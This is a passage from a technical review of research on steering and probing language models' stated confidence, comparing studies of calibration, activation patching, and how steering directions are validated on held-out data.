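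The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar take their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. At most, the activations could reflect preparation for that reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the model stated higher confidence on the problems it was more likely to get wrong. The high-confidence and low-accuracy groups would then share many problems, so the two differences in means would tend to point in opposite directions. The −0.63 would then mostly reflect how the model behaved under the joint prompt rather than how it represents confidence. Comparing the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy under the two prompts would help test this explanation.

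Miao and Ungar report that steering under the joint prompt reduced accuracy, and that accuracy fell further the more they moved stated confidence. They don't separate the results for raising and lowering confidence, which would help identify the cause. If the opposed directions were responsible, lowering confidence should have raised accuracy, whereas general damage from large pushes would reduce accuracy either way. They avoid the problem by asking for confidence in a separate run.

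### Confidence in the chosen answer

The answer-substitution experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct evidence that stated confidence can be independent of correctness. In it, a plausible wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the true one did. When they repeated their search for the components behind the drop, the plausible wrong answers led to the same ten components as the true ones, and unrelated phrases led to seven of the ten. They interpret these components as producing confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, right or wrong.

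Zhao and colleagues then ran the same kind of search for the components that retrieve the fact, using the answer's logit in place of the confidence measure. The two searches shared three of their top ten components and seven of their top twenty. The retrieval components also extended into the early and middle layers, while the confidence components were concentrated in later ones. So the two processes share some components, but most of the important ones differ.

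The main weakness of the substitution experiment is that its search excludes the questions on which the true answer raised confidence, where an effect of correctness would be most likely to appear. Testing wrong answers and unrelated phrases on those questions too would show whether the rise is specific to true answers. Until then, the result describes one kind of confident error in one small model, and stated confidence in general may depend more on correctness than this result suggests.

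Kumaran tests a broader claim about commitment in eight models. Each model answers a question and rates its confidence. In a separate prompt, it then chooses whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran compares how well confidence predicts that choice with how well it predicts correctness:

gap = AUROC for the choice − AUROC for correctness

In four models that answered two sets of questions without written reasoning, the gap for stated confidence ranged from +0.05 to +0.26. The gap for token-probability confidence ranged from −0.06 to +0.14, with a median of about 0.02. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern, with a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

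A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 50%, its ratings perfectly predict whether it answers, but they predict correctness only as well as the model's evidence allows. Kumaran therefore removes the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence can predict and tests the remainder. For the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component for commitment.

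However, this doesn't rule out that the model is misjudging how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a token probability of 60%, and answers of this kind are right 60% of the time. Random error in its internal estimate puts one answer at 80% and the other at 40%. The model states those numbers, shows the first answer and withholds the second. The remainders, +20 and −20 points, predict the choice perfectly but don't predict correctness, even though the model has no commitment signal, only an inaccurate estimate of being right. Kumaran expects random error to predict neither the choice nor correctness, but that holds only if the error affects the rating and not the choice. So there is good evidence that part of stated confidence is unrelated to correctness, but weaker evidence that this part represents commitment.

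The activations in Gemma 4 are consistent with either explanation. Just after the model answered, before it saw the prompt offering the choice to withhold its answer, the probe directions for correctness and for that choice had a cosine similarity of −0.01. The outputs of the choice probe fell into two clear clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of the trials, and the model later withheld 15.3% of its answers.

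### Steering the decision to withhold an answer

Kumaran used steering to test whether the commitment signal affects behaviour. Kumaran split the stated-confidence and token-probability vectors into a shared direction and two remainders. The shared direction lies halfway between the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1, and each remainder is the part of one vector at right angles to the other.

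Kumaran tested the two remainders on 200 questions not used to build the vectors, adding each remainder at the last token of the prompt that offers the choice, scaled to 12% of the activation's length there. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already withheld few answers. The token-probability remainder also changed how often the model withheld answers.

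So the part of the stated-confidence vector that token probabilities don't account for can change whether the model withholds an answer. But the experiment measured the overall share of answers withheld, which rises by the same amount whether the extra withheld answers are right or wrong. Kumaran also did not measure stated confidence under steering, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same steering would make stated confidence more accurate.

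### When the model computes its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked when a model produces its confidence estimate. Their prompt contains, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gives its rating. A transformer's activations at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model must compute whatever the newline's activation contains before it processes the request for a rating.

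The model might either compute its confidence at the final colon, directly from the question and answer, or compute it as it processes the answer, store it at the newline and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, on trivia questions.

| Position | Effect of steering on stated confidence | Recovery after restoring the original activation |
|---|---|---|
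| Colon just before the answer | None | None |
| Newline just after the answer | Strong, peaking at layers 21–25 | 24.3% at layer 25 |
| Next token after the newline | None | −1.4% at layer 25 |
| Final colon | Strong, peaking at layers 30–35 | Nearly complete in late layers |

The steering vector was the average activation on 25 high-confidence trials minus the average on 25 low-confidence trials. Adding it at the newline raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Steering at the newline had its largest effect in earlier layers than steering at the final colon did, as expected if the model stores its confidence first and retrieves it later.

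The last column comes from activation patching, which tests whether one activation is enough to restore a behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, and stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put the original activation back at a single position and layer. This recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence at the newline and nearly all of it at the final colon. The colon result is less informative because the model produces its rating directly from that activation.

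The newline might instead store the answer's content, which later layers could use to compute a rating. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved newline activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect, even though they also brought in activations from a different question and answer.

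Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asks for a single digit. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed the digit in up to about 21% of trials. Blocking it from the final colon to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10%, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. Blocking it from the newline to the answer changed the digit in about 20%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. These results suggest that information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

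The stored estimate is probably only one of several routes, because restoring it recovers so little of the lost confidence. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the newline to the final colon had no effect, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to information travelling through the tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping gave similar results, but replacing the newline's activation with an average did not disrupt the rating. Information about confidence was also present throughout the written reasoning, especially near the end.

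This account applies to confidence in an answer the model has already given. Miao and Ungar's rating prompt contains no answer, so their confidence direction concerns the model's forecast of whether it will succeed and may differ from the direction at the newline.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored signal as a rich evaluation of the answer's quality. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%. However, explaining stated confidence is different from predicting whether the answer is right. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence, so whatever else the model evaluates did not make its ratings better than token probabilities at this task.

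### From decodable to used

A successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses the decoded information. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and stated confidence from the activation at the token after the newline. But steering there had no effect, and restoring the original activation recovered nothing, so the rating did not measurably depend on the information at that position.

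The case for a hidden accuracy signal has the same gap. Miao and Ungar write that the generation process fails to use the signal, and the weak overlap between their directions makes this plausible. But they removed the accuracy directions only from recorded activations, then measured how well probes still worked. They did not test removal while the model was generating a rating. A direct test would remove the accuracy directions during generation, or push activations along them, and check whether stated confidence changes. A change would mean that the model does use the signal, but badly.

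Even a null result from such a test would need careful interpretation, because steering changes one direction at one place. The model might combine the same information in a way that this change doesn't affect, or get it from other tokens.

A researcher can still use the accuracy probe to correct stated confidence. The probe's estimate has to predict accuracy on new questions, whether or not the model itself relies on it. Miao and Ungar's steering pipeline uses the probe to set a target for each question.

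### What a confidence vector leaves out

Let a be the accuracy probe's weights and v the confidence vector. Steering changes the probe's reading from a·h to

a·(h + αv) = a·h + α(a·v)

If the accuracy direction a and the confidence vector v are at right angles, a·v is zero, so adding v doesn't change the accuracy reading at that layer. A researcher can then change the stated number without disturbing the estimate of accuracy, but v provides no information about accuracy along a.

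Kumaran and colleagues' vector supports the same conclusion without a probe. They built it from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, using only trials the model had answered correctly. The vector therefore cannot come from a contrast between right and wrong answers, yet adding it strongly changed the model's stated confidence.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of two answers, and a good accuracy probe estimates 85% for the first and 30% for the second. Subtracting the confidence vector with the same strength might lower both to about 60%. That would reduce the average overconfidence, but the user still could not tell which answer to trust. Reaching 85% and 30% requires subtracting a little of the vector for the first answer and much more for the second, and choosing those amounts requires the probe or another source of information about accuracy.

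## How is a steering direction validated on held-out data?

A confidence vector has to pass two tests on questions that were not used to build it. Adding it should change the model's stated confidence, and the new confidence should match accuracy better than the old. Researchers have tested the first effect more thoroughly than the second.

### The order of a sound test

A researcher first computes the vector on training questions, using enough of them to make it stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested how many examples this takes on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of chat models. For each dataset, Braun compared a reference vector built from 500 pairs of contrasting examples with vectors built from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.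 These figures are slightly inflated because the reference includes the subset. By this standard, the vector that Kumaran and colleagues built from 25 trials per group may be quite noisy.

The researcher then uses validation questions to choose the layer, token position and strength. Miao and Ungar compared adding the vector at the last token of the prompt, at every token of the answer, and at both. Steering the answer tokens gave the most stable results. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested every layer on validation questions. The best layer was similar for many datasets, so the paper fixed one layer per model for all later tests.

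Researchers can also shorten the list of candidate layers without steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. A measure based on the logit lens had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 with how well steering worked at each layer.

The researcher uses the test questions only once, at the end. They should have the same mix of easy and hard questions as ordinary use. Kumaran and colleagues drew half of their 200 steering questions from the top three confidence classes and half from the bottom three. This makes it easy to see confidence move in both directions, but an ECE computed on such a sample would not describe the model's usual calibration.

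If the method works on the test questions, the researcher applies it to other datasets and prompts without changing the vector, layer or strength.

### What leaks when the test data set the strength

Suppose steering has no effect on calibration, so the true ECE is 0.15 at each of 41 strengths, and each measured ECE has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 41 results will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations below the true value. A researcher who picks the best strength on the test questions would then report an ECE of about 0.11. Trying every strength at each of 32 layers would lower the reported ECE to about 0.08. In practice, the errors are correlated because neighbouring strengths give similar answers to the same questions, so the reported ECE would fall by less than this.

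Tuning the steering strength on test data also uses information about how often the model is correct on the test set. If a steered model states nearly the same confidence on every question, its ECE is close to the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. Suppose that accuracy is 60% on the validation questions and 40% on a new dataset. If the chosen strength brings confidence to 60%, the model's ECE on the new dataset is 0.20. Retuning the strength on the new dataset can bring the ECE to zero, but this requires knowing the correct answers, which a user may not have.

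Related versions of one question can cause leakage even when the researcher never tunes on the test set. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test data, a probe can do well by recognising the question. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) avoids this by keeping all rewrites of a sentence in the same split. Miao and Ungar's 11 framings of each question also need to be kept together in one split.

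Leakage can be small. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect correct answers, then checked two of them for leakage by choosing the number of dimensions using only the training data. AUROC changed from 0.910 to 0.905 in one model and from 0.761 to 0.788 in the other, both well within the variation between test folds. However, they had only ten options to choose from. A search over dozens of strengths and layers is more likely to find a setting that scores well by chance.

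### How many questions ECE needs

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose that it states 50% on 20 questions. It will often get 8 or 12 right instead of 10, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, errors in different bins cannot cancel. For a calibrated model, the average gap in bin k is roughly

E|pₖ − oₖ| ≈ 0.8 · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ)

If the model's confidence is spread evenly over ten bins, this gives the following results.

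| Test questions | Questions per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

On 200 questions, an ECE of 0.07 is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, and a drop from 0.10 to 0.07 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Using fewer bins puts more questions in each, but lets overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that image classifiers often put most of their predictions into one or two of 15 bins. The same happens with language models that nearly always state 95% or 100% confidence, so most of their answers may fall into only one or two of ten bins.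 *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compared several ways of estimating ECE and advises against using any of them on very small samples. Above 300 samples, many performed similarly.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on which questions the test set happened to include. The researcher draws a new set of the same size from the test questions, with replacement, and recomputes the ECE. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The researcher should draw whole questions, with all their attempts, because 50 attempts at one question are not 50 independent cases. To test whether steering lowers the ECE, the researcher scores the steered and unsteered models on the same draw each time and records the difference.

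The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE, and each draw adds some noise. Reporting the Brier score also helps because it doesn't depend on bins. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead gives an interval for a squared version of the error, and this interval includes zero when the estimate is small enough. Miao and Ungar report their calibration results without intervals, which makes small differences between methods hard to judge.

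### Control directions

Adding a large vector in any direction to a model's activations can disrupt the model. If this lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence, the model will look better calibrated even if the vector has nothing to do with confidence. Researchers can check for this by steering with unrelated vectors of the same length.

Cho and colleagues ran such a test on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They tried to change whether the model's answers were correct, not the confidence it stated. "Confidence" in their title means the model's internal representation of correctness. They derived a direction from 200 questions and steered with it on the other 617, at strengths from −5 to +5. At the maximum strength, the added vector was a quarter as long as the average activation. The controls were a random direction and the same random direction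 with its component along the learned direction removed.

In Qwen2 7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with steering at −5, and 52% at +5. Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment in five other models. The table gives the fall in the error rate from −5 to +5, in percentage points.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
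| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

Cho and colleagues give significance tests only for Qwen2 7B, where the learned direction had a clear effect (p < 0.001) and the two controls did not (p = 0.81 and 0.92). Their test treats the runs at −5 and +5 as independent samples, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, so an effect below about 5.5 points could easily be chance. The learned direction's effect exceeds this threshold in both Qwen models and the smallest Llama, but not in the other three models. In Gemma, both controls changed the error rate more than the learned direction did, but with the opposite sign. A paired test might be more sensitive, because every run used the same questions.

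Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so wording alone could affect the score. They also appear to have chosen the layer using all 817 questions, including the 617 they later steered on.

The second control adds little to the first. A random direction is already almost orthogonal to the learned one, so removing its component along the learned direction barely changes it. Testing many random directions would be more informative. If the learned direction were no different in kind from 20 random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest effect.

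A stricter control is to shuffle the "high confidence" and "low confidence" labels among the training examples, recompute the vector, and tune its strength in the same way as the real one. Unlike most random directions, the shuffled-label vector lies in the part of the space where activations vary.

### Transfer to other datasets and models

Miao and Ungar tested whether a vector computed only from the mathematics problems in MATH also works on MMLU, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. They also applied vectors from base models to the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' mean stated confidence on MMLU, in percent. The pattern was similar on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

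| Model | Test | α = −0.75 | Unsteered | α = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH vector on MMLU | 3.6 | 18.7 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH vector on MMLU | 8.1 | 33.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH vector on MMLU | 58.3 | 64.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Base-model vector | 11.4 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Base-model vector | 37.6 | 63.2 | 90.2 |
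| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Base-model vector | 38.6 | 88.4 | 98.6 |

The vectors move confidence in the intended direction in every row, so they are not specific to mathematics or to base models. But Miao and Ungar report only mean confidence in these experiments and don't compare it with accuracy. To show that calibration transfers, they would need to choose a steering strength on MATH, apply it unchanged to MMLU, and report the ECE and Brier score there.

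A steering strength chosen on one dataset may not carry over to another. At α = +0.25, the MATH vector raised Qwen's mean confidence by 16.1 points on MATH but by only 3.1 points on MMLU. Confidence can also change abruptly with strength. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it fell from 85.8% at α = −0.25 to 39.2% at α = −0.50, so a small error in the strength could change confidence by tens of points.

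Mean confidence without steering also differs between Miao and Ungar's experiments. Llama's on MMLU is 18.7% in the transfer test but 48.5% in the main steering experiment. The source of the vector cannot explain this, because they add no vector at α = 0. The gap is about 24 points for Llama on TriviaQA and 30 on TruthfulQA, and 11 to 26 points for Mistral, but at most 3 points for Qwen. The paper does not explain the gap, which could come from different prompts or samples of questions. For Llama on MMLU, it is about as large as the effect of steering at −0.75 in the main experiment, which lowered confidence to 18.9%, so a strength tuned under one set of conditions would be badly wrong under the other.

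Evidence from other behaviours suggests that how well a vector works on a new dataset depends mainly on how steerable that dataset is, and much less on where the vector came from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found this for vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. The result held when the two effects were measured on separate halves of the data, so that they did not share the same random errors. Cosine similarity between vectors was a poor predictor of whether they would work on other datasets. One vector worked on other datasets without resembling their vectors, while in another model the vectors were moderately similar but had no effect.

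A steering vector's ability to change confidence may transfer to new datasets better than a probe's estimate of how much to change it. Cho and colleagues trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, where the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained directly on HaluEval reached about 0.98, which means the information was there but in a different direction. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUROC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. A steering method that takes its targets from a probe should also be tested on held-out datasets, because a probe that ranks answers backwards would raise confidence in the wrong ones.

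Changing the prompt can also help show what the vector represents. Miao and Ungar compute their vector just before the model writes a number, so it might partly represent "write a large number" rather than confidence. Asking the model for the probability that the answer is wrong would separate the two, because adding a confidence vector should lower that probability and adding a large-number vector should raise it.

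### Questions that move the wrong way

Mean confidence can rise even when confidence falls on many questions. If steering adds 20 points to the confidence in two thirds of the answers and subtracts 10 from the rest, the mean rises by 10. Adding the same amount to every answer's confidence leaves discrimination unchanged, but uneven changes can reorder the answers and make discrimination worse.

Tan and colleagues first measured this problem on a large scale, using two chat models from 2023 and 2024 and 40 datasets, most of them about personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer showing the target behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. They then fitted a line to these differences and used its slope as the effect of steering on that question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative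 slopes, meaning that steering towards the target behaviour made the target answer less likely relative to the other answer. Some of the variation came from irrelevant features, such as whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the training examples were balanced between the two.

They also tested prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering was weaker on average with these prompts than with the original one, and it carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a concern for confidence vectors because a cautionary note in the prompt can greatly change the model's stated confidence.

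Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results with seven kinds of training prompt in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. No kind of prompt was clearly best, although vectors from different prompts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. In a longer version of the paper, Braun puts the average share moved the wrong way at 29% to 43%, depending on the prompt. Better training prompts therefore seem unlikely to solve the problem.

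Two properties of the training activations predicted where steering would be reliable. One is directional agreement. Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector, and steering worked better when these pointed the same way as their average. The other is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector, measured as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's positions along the vector. A researcher can compute both before doing any steering. For Miao and Ungar's vector, directional agreement is the cosine similarity between each question's contrast δ(q) and the average v.

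*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. However, they measured separation by the raw size of the gap, whereas d′ divides the gap by the spread within each group. A gap of 4 with a spread of 4 separates the groups less well than a gap of 2 with a spread of 1. They also scored free text with a judge model instead of comparing the logits of two answers. The predictors may still fail outside multiple-choice questions, so they can't replace a test of steering itself.

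Miao and Ungar's steering tables contain only averages, so it is unclear how often confidence vectors shift stated confidence the wrong way on individual questions. Their high-confidence and low-confidence activations separate clearly in later layers, which is a good sign. A direct test would fit a slope of stated confidence against steering strength for each test question and report the share of slopes below zero. This would require several samples per question at each strength, because random variation in stated confidence can look like a reversed effect.

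### Side effects

Steering that improves calibration could still make the model less useful. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score steered replies from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the same behaviours instead. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages include very strong steering, and both scores fell steadily as the strength increased. The target behaviour usually peaked at low or moderate strength and then declined.

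The size of the push therefore matters. Kumaran and colleagues used pushes of 6% or 15% of the activation length and report that these kept the model within its normal range. Miao and Ungar used pushes of up to 75% in their transfer tests and up to 200% in their search over strengths. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering vectors for other behaviours can change how readily a model refuses harmful requests.

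Validation needs to measure accuracy whenever the model answers and rates its confidence in the same reply. If steering makes more answers wrong, lower confidence may perfectly match the lower accuracy, but the user is worse off. Asking for the confidence in a separate run, as Miao and Ungar do, leaves the answers unchanged.

When asked for only a number, a steered model that has lost fluency may reply with text that contains no valid number. Dropping those replies changes which questions count towards the ECE, so a researcher should report how many there were at each steering strength and compare the steered and unsteered models on the same questions.

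## Can one fixed vector calibrate a model?

Fixed steering uses the same vector at the same strength on every question. It can bring a very overconfident model's average confidence down to its accuracy, which may remove nearly all of the ECE. For example, Zhao and colleagues reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020. But in most of their experiments, subtracting the same number of points from every stated confidence would have improved the Brier score about as much. That kind of correction doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

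### What a uniform shift repairs

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions with 95% confidence on each and gets 80% right. It also answers 50 hard questions with 85% confidence on each and gets 40% right. Its average confidence is 90% and its overall accuracy is 60%, so subtracting 30 points from every confidence would make the two averages match.

| | Stated on easy questions | Stated on hard questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
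|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.71 |
| 30 points lower | 65% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.71 |
| True rates | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The shift corrects the average and halves the ECE, but confidence is now 15 points too low on the easy questions and 15 points too high on the hard ones. The AUROC stays the same, as it does under any correction that preserves the order of the answers. In the models that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 and an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. A shift might remove much of that ECE, but the ranking would remain little better than chance. A model can also rank its answers well while stating numbers that are much too high. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore judges confidence by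 AUROC instead of ECE or the Brier score.

The Brier score after a uniform shift is easy to calculate. If B is the original score, g is average confidence minus accuracy, and the shift subtracts s from every stated probability, the new score is

B − 2sg + s²

This is lowest at s = g, where it equals B − g². In the example, that is 0.313 − 0.30² = 0.223. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a model's probabilities can't go below zero.

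However, adding a fixed vector to a model's activations doesn't shift every stated number by the same amount. Models tend to use only a few round numbers, so one number can cover many different internal states. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 32B stated only eight different confidence values when labeling film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. More than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

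Suppose a model outputs 95% confidence when some internal score is above 2, and 70% when the score is between 1 and 2. Two answers with scores of 3.5 and 2.5 both get 95%. If steering lowers both scores by 1.2, to 2.3 and 1.3, the first answer still gets 95% but the second gets 70%. A fixed vector can therefore separate answers that were tied, which improves discrimination if correct answers tend to have higher internal scores. It can also create ties by pushing answers with different confidence ratings down to the same low number.

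Comparing AUROC with and without steering would show which effect is larger. Zhao and colleagues evaluate their interventions with ECE and the Brier score, which give only indirect evidence about ranking.

### Steering ten components or replacing their outputs

Zhao and colleagues intervene only while the model is rating its confidence, so its answers and accuracy don't change. They edit the ten components that their search ranked highest, in one of two ways. Steering, as described earlier, subtracts α times each component's vector from its output h. Mean ablation discards the output and puts a fixed average in its place:

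h → h̄

The difference between steering and mean ablation matters when a component responds differently to two questions. If its outputs are 9 and 6 along some coordinate and steering subtracts 4, they become 5 and 2, so the gap of 3 remains. Mean ablation gives both questions the same value, so the model can still state different levels of confidence only because of information that reaches the output through other components.

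They tested both methods on PopQA (14,267 questions), MMLU (14,042) and NQOpen (3,610 questions that people typed into Google). The table lists the steering strength with the lowest ECE in each case.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE, mean ablation | ECE, best steering | Brier before | Brier, best steering | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 | 0.6 |
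| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.6 |

For Qwen on PopQA, the best intervention reduced ECE by about 78%. The gains were largest on the two sets of open-ended factual questions, where both models' confidence far exceeded their accuracy. On MMLU, the models started out less overconfident, and steering reduced ECE by a smaller percentage.

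Mean ablation was much less reliable. It slightly beat steering for Llama on PopQA, but on MMLU it left the same model's ECE almost unchanged and raised its Brier score from 0.265 to 0.269. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it works when the overconfidence signal is concentrated in the chosen components and fails when it is more spread out. A simpler possibility is that average confidence landed close to Llama's accuracy on PopQA mostly by luck, since mean ablation has no strength to adjust and its fixed outputs determine the average.

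Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the search and the steering on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Nine of the top ten components were the same on PopQA and NQOpen.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | ECE before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.647 | 0.419 | 0.203 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
| NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.528 | 0.347 | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.615 |

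Steering worked on both datasets. Mean ablation worked on PopQA but did almost nothing on NQOpen, even though it replaced nearly the same components. The replication shows that steering can lower average overconfidence in a model more than twice the size, but it reports only ECE, so it can't show whether the steered confidence is more useful for choosing between answers.

### The dose-response curve

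As the steering strength increases, ECE usually falls to a minimum and then rises or levels off. The table shows ECE at each strength for the 3B models on NQOpen and MMLU.

| α | Qwen, NQOpen | Llama, NQOpen | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.507 | 0.281 | 0.171 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.250 | 0.112 |
| 0.4 | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.145 | 0.196 | 0.095 |
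| 0.6 | 0.103 | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0.142 | 0.091 | 0.197 | 0.079 |
| 0.8 | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.074 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the best α is about 0.5 to 0.6 in four of their six combinations of model and dataset, and conclude that α needs little tuning. A strength of 0.6 is the best or close to the best in every column here, but the effect of missing the optimum varies. For Qwen on NQOpen, moving α by 0.2 from the optimum in either direction doubles the ECE, while for Llama on the same questions, any α from 0.6 to 0.8 gives almost the same ECE. But Llama's Brier score worsens from 0.199 at α = 0.6 to 0.210 at 0.8, so the quality of the estimates can change even when the ECE barely does.

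They offer two explanations for why stronger steering does worse. The ten components may be only part of the system that estimates confidence, in which case a large push would disrupt useful computation elsewhere. Or the vector, an average over many questions, may only approximate the right direction for each one, so a larger α would magnify the error.

Neither explanation is needed for Qwen on NQOpen, where steering at α = 0.8 most likely pushed confidence close to zero on almost every question, well past the point where it matched accuracy. Qwen's average stated confidence was 75.9% before steering. Subtracting the ECE of 55.1 points gives an accuracy of 20.8%, assuming the model was overconfident at every level of confidence. A model with that accuracy that stated 1% on every question would have an ECE of 0.198 and a Brier score of 0.204. Qwen's actual scores at α = 0.8 were 0.201 and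 0.204.

Steering ten components at once may also make it easy to overshoot. Part of the change that a late component's vector measures comes from earlier components in the list, so steering those should already move the late component's output some of the way before the experimenter subtracts its vector. The combined push would then be larger than α alone would produce. Comparing the effect of steering all ten together with the sum of their individual effects would test this.

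The curve for Qwen on MMLU has a different problem: its lowest ECE is still 0.188. Steering slightly harder than that point raises the ECE, which suggests that the model is already underconfident on many questions while still overconfident on many others. If it were overconfident on every question, slightly stronger steering would lower the ECE. No single strength can correct both errors. Miao and Ungar avoid this limit by varying the strength of their vector by question.

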